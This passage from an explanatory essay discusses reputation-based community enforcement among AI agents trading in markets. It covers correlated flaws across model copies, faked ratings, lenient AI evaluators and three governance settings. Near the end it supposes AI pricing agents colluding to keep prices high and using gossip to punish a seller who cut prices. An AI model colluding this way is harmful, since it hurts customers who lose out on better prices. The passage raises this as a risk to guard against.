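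Using several models would make a total failure less likely. With ten models of 100 agents each, and an independent 1 percent chance of a flaw in each model, the chance that at least one group fails is about 10 percent. In nearly all of those cases, only one group would fail and the other 900 agents would still be sound. They could keep cooperating if they could recognize which model a partner runs on, but under permanent contagion the 100 flawed agents would ruin cooperation for everyone.

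Shared models could affect reputations in a similar way. Copies that read the same report should disagree about it less often, which would help norms such as stern judging. Pires and colleagues found that some models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged very consistently across different names and situations. But if such a model misjudges someone, asking more copies won't correct the mistake. None of these experiments measured how often copies fail together, so the size of both effects is unknown.

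### Whether to rely on community enforcement

The case for community enforcement is strongest where other remedies cost too much. Nobody will go to court over one cent, the median payment in Ramji and colleagues' data, and the two sides may be in different countries. Agents can check a record before every deal, and the experiments suggest that many of them behave better when others will hear about their conduct. Tewolde and colleagues found that cooperation under their four arrangements increased when they simulated populations in which the more successful models spread, so competition between models need not destroy cooperation.

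The case for relying on reputation is weaker for larger sums. The best reputations can be the most tempting to exploit, ratings are easy to fake, and the models that judge conduct may be too lenient. Contracts and mediation did better in Tewolde and colleagues' comparison, and holding payment until the work is done leaves the seller less to steal. Someone then has to keep the evaluator honest, the same problem Milgrom and colleagues found with their judge.

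The choice also depends on who governs the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report prepared for the Australian government, distinguish three settings. In the first, a single organization governs all the agents and can shut down one that cheats. In the second, several organizations agree on common rules, which could include shared records and penalties for principals. The third is an open environment with no central authority, where many of the necessary controls are beyond any one organization's reach. Agents in open environments need community enforcement most, but it is also hardest there to find anyone to maintain the identities and records it depends on.

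Better enforcement can harm outsiders. Suppose ten companies let AI agents set their prices. For these agents, cooperating could mean keeping prices high, and cheating could mean cutting them. Gossip about who had cut prices would then help the sellers punish the company that gave customers a better deal. The folk theorems apply to price-fixing as much as to honest trade, and Quebec's maple syrup cartel already relies on monitoring each member. The experiments described here didn't test price-fixing, however.

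Principal binding would help such a cartel too, since a member could no longer undercut the others under a new name. A market could reduce this risk by giving buyers the records they need of whether sellers delivered what they promised, without giving rival sellers a shared record of one another's discounts.
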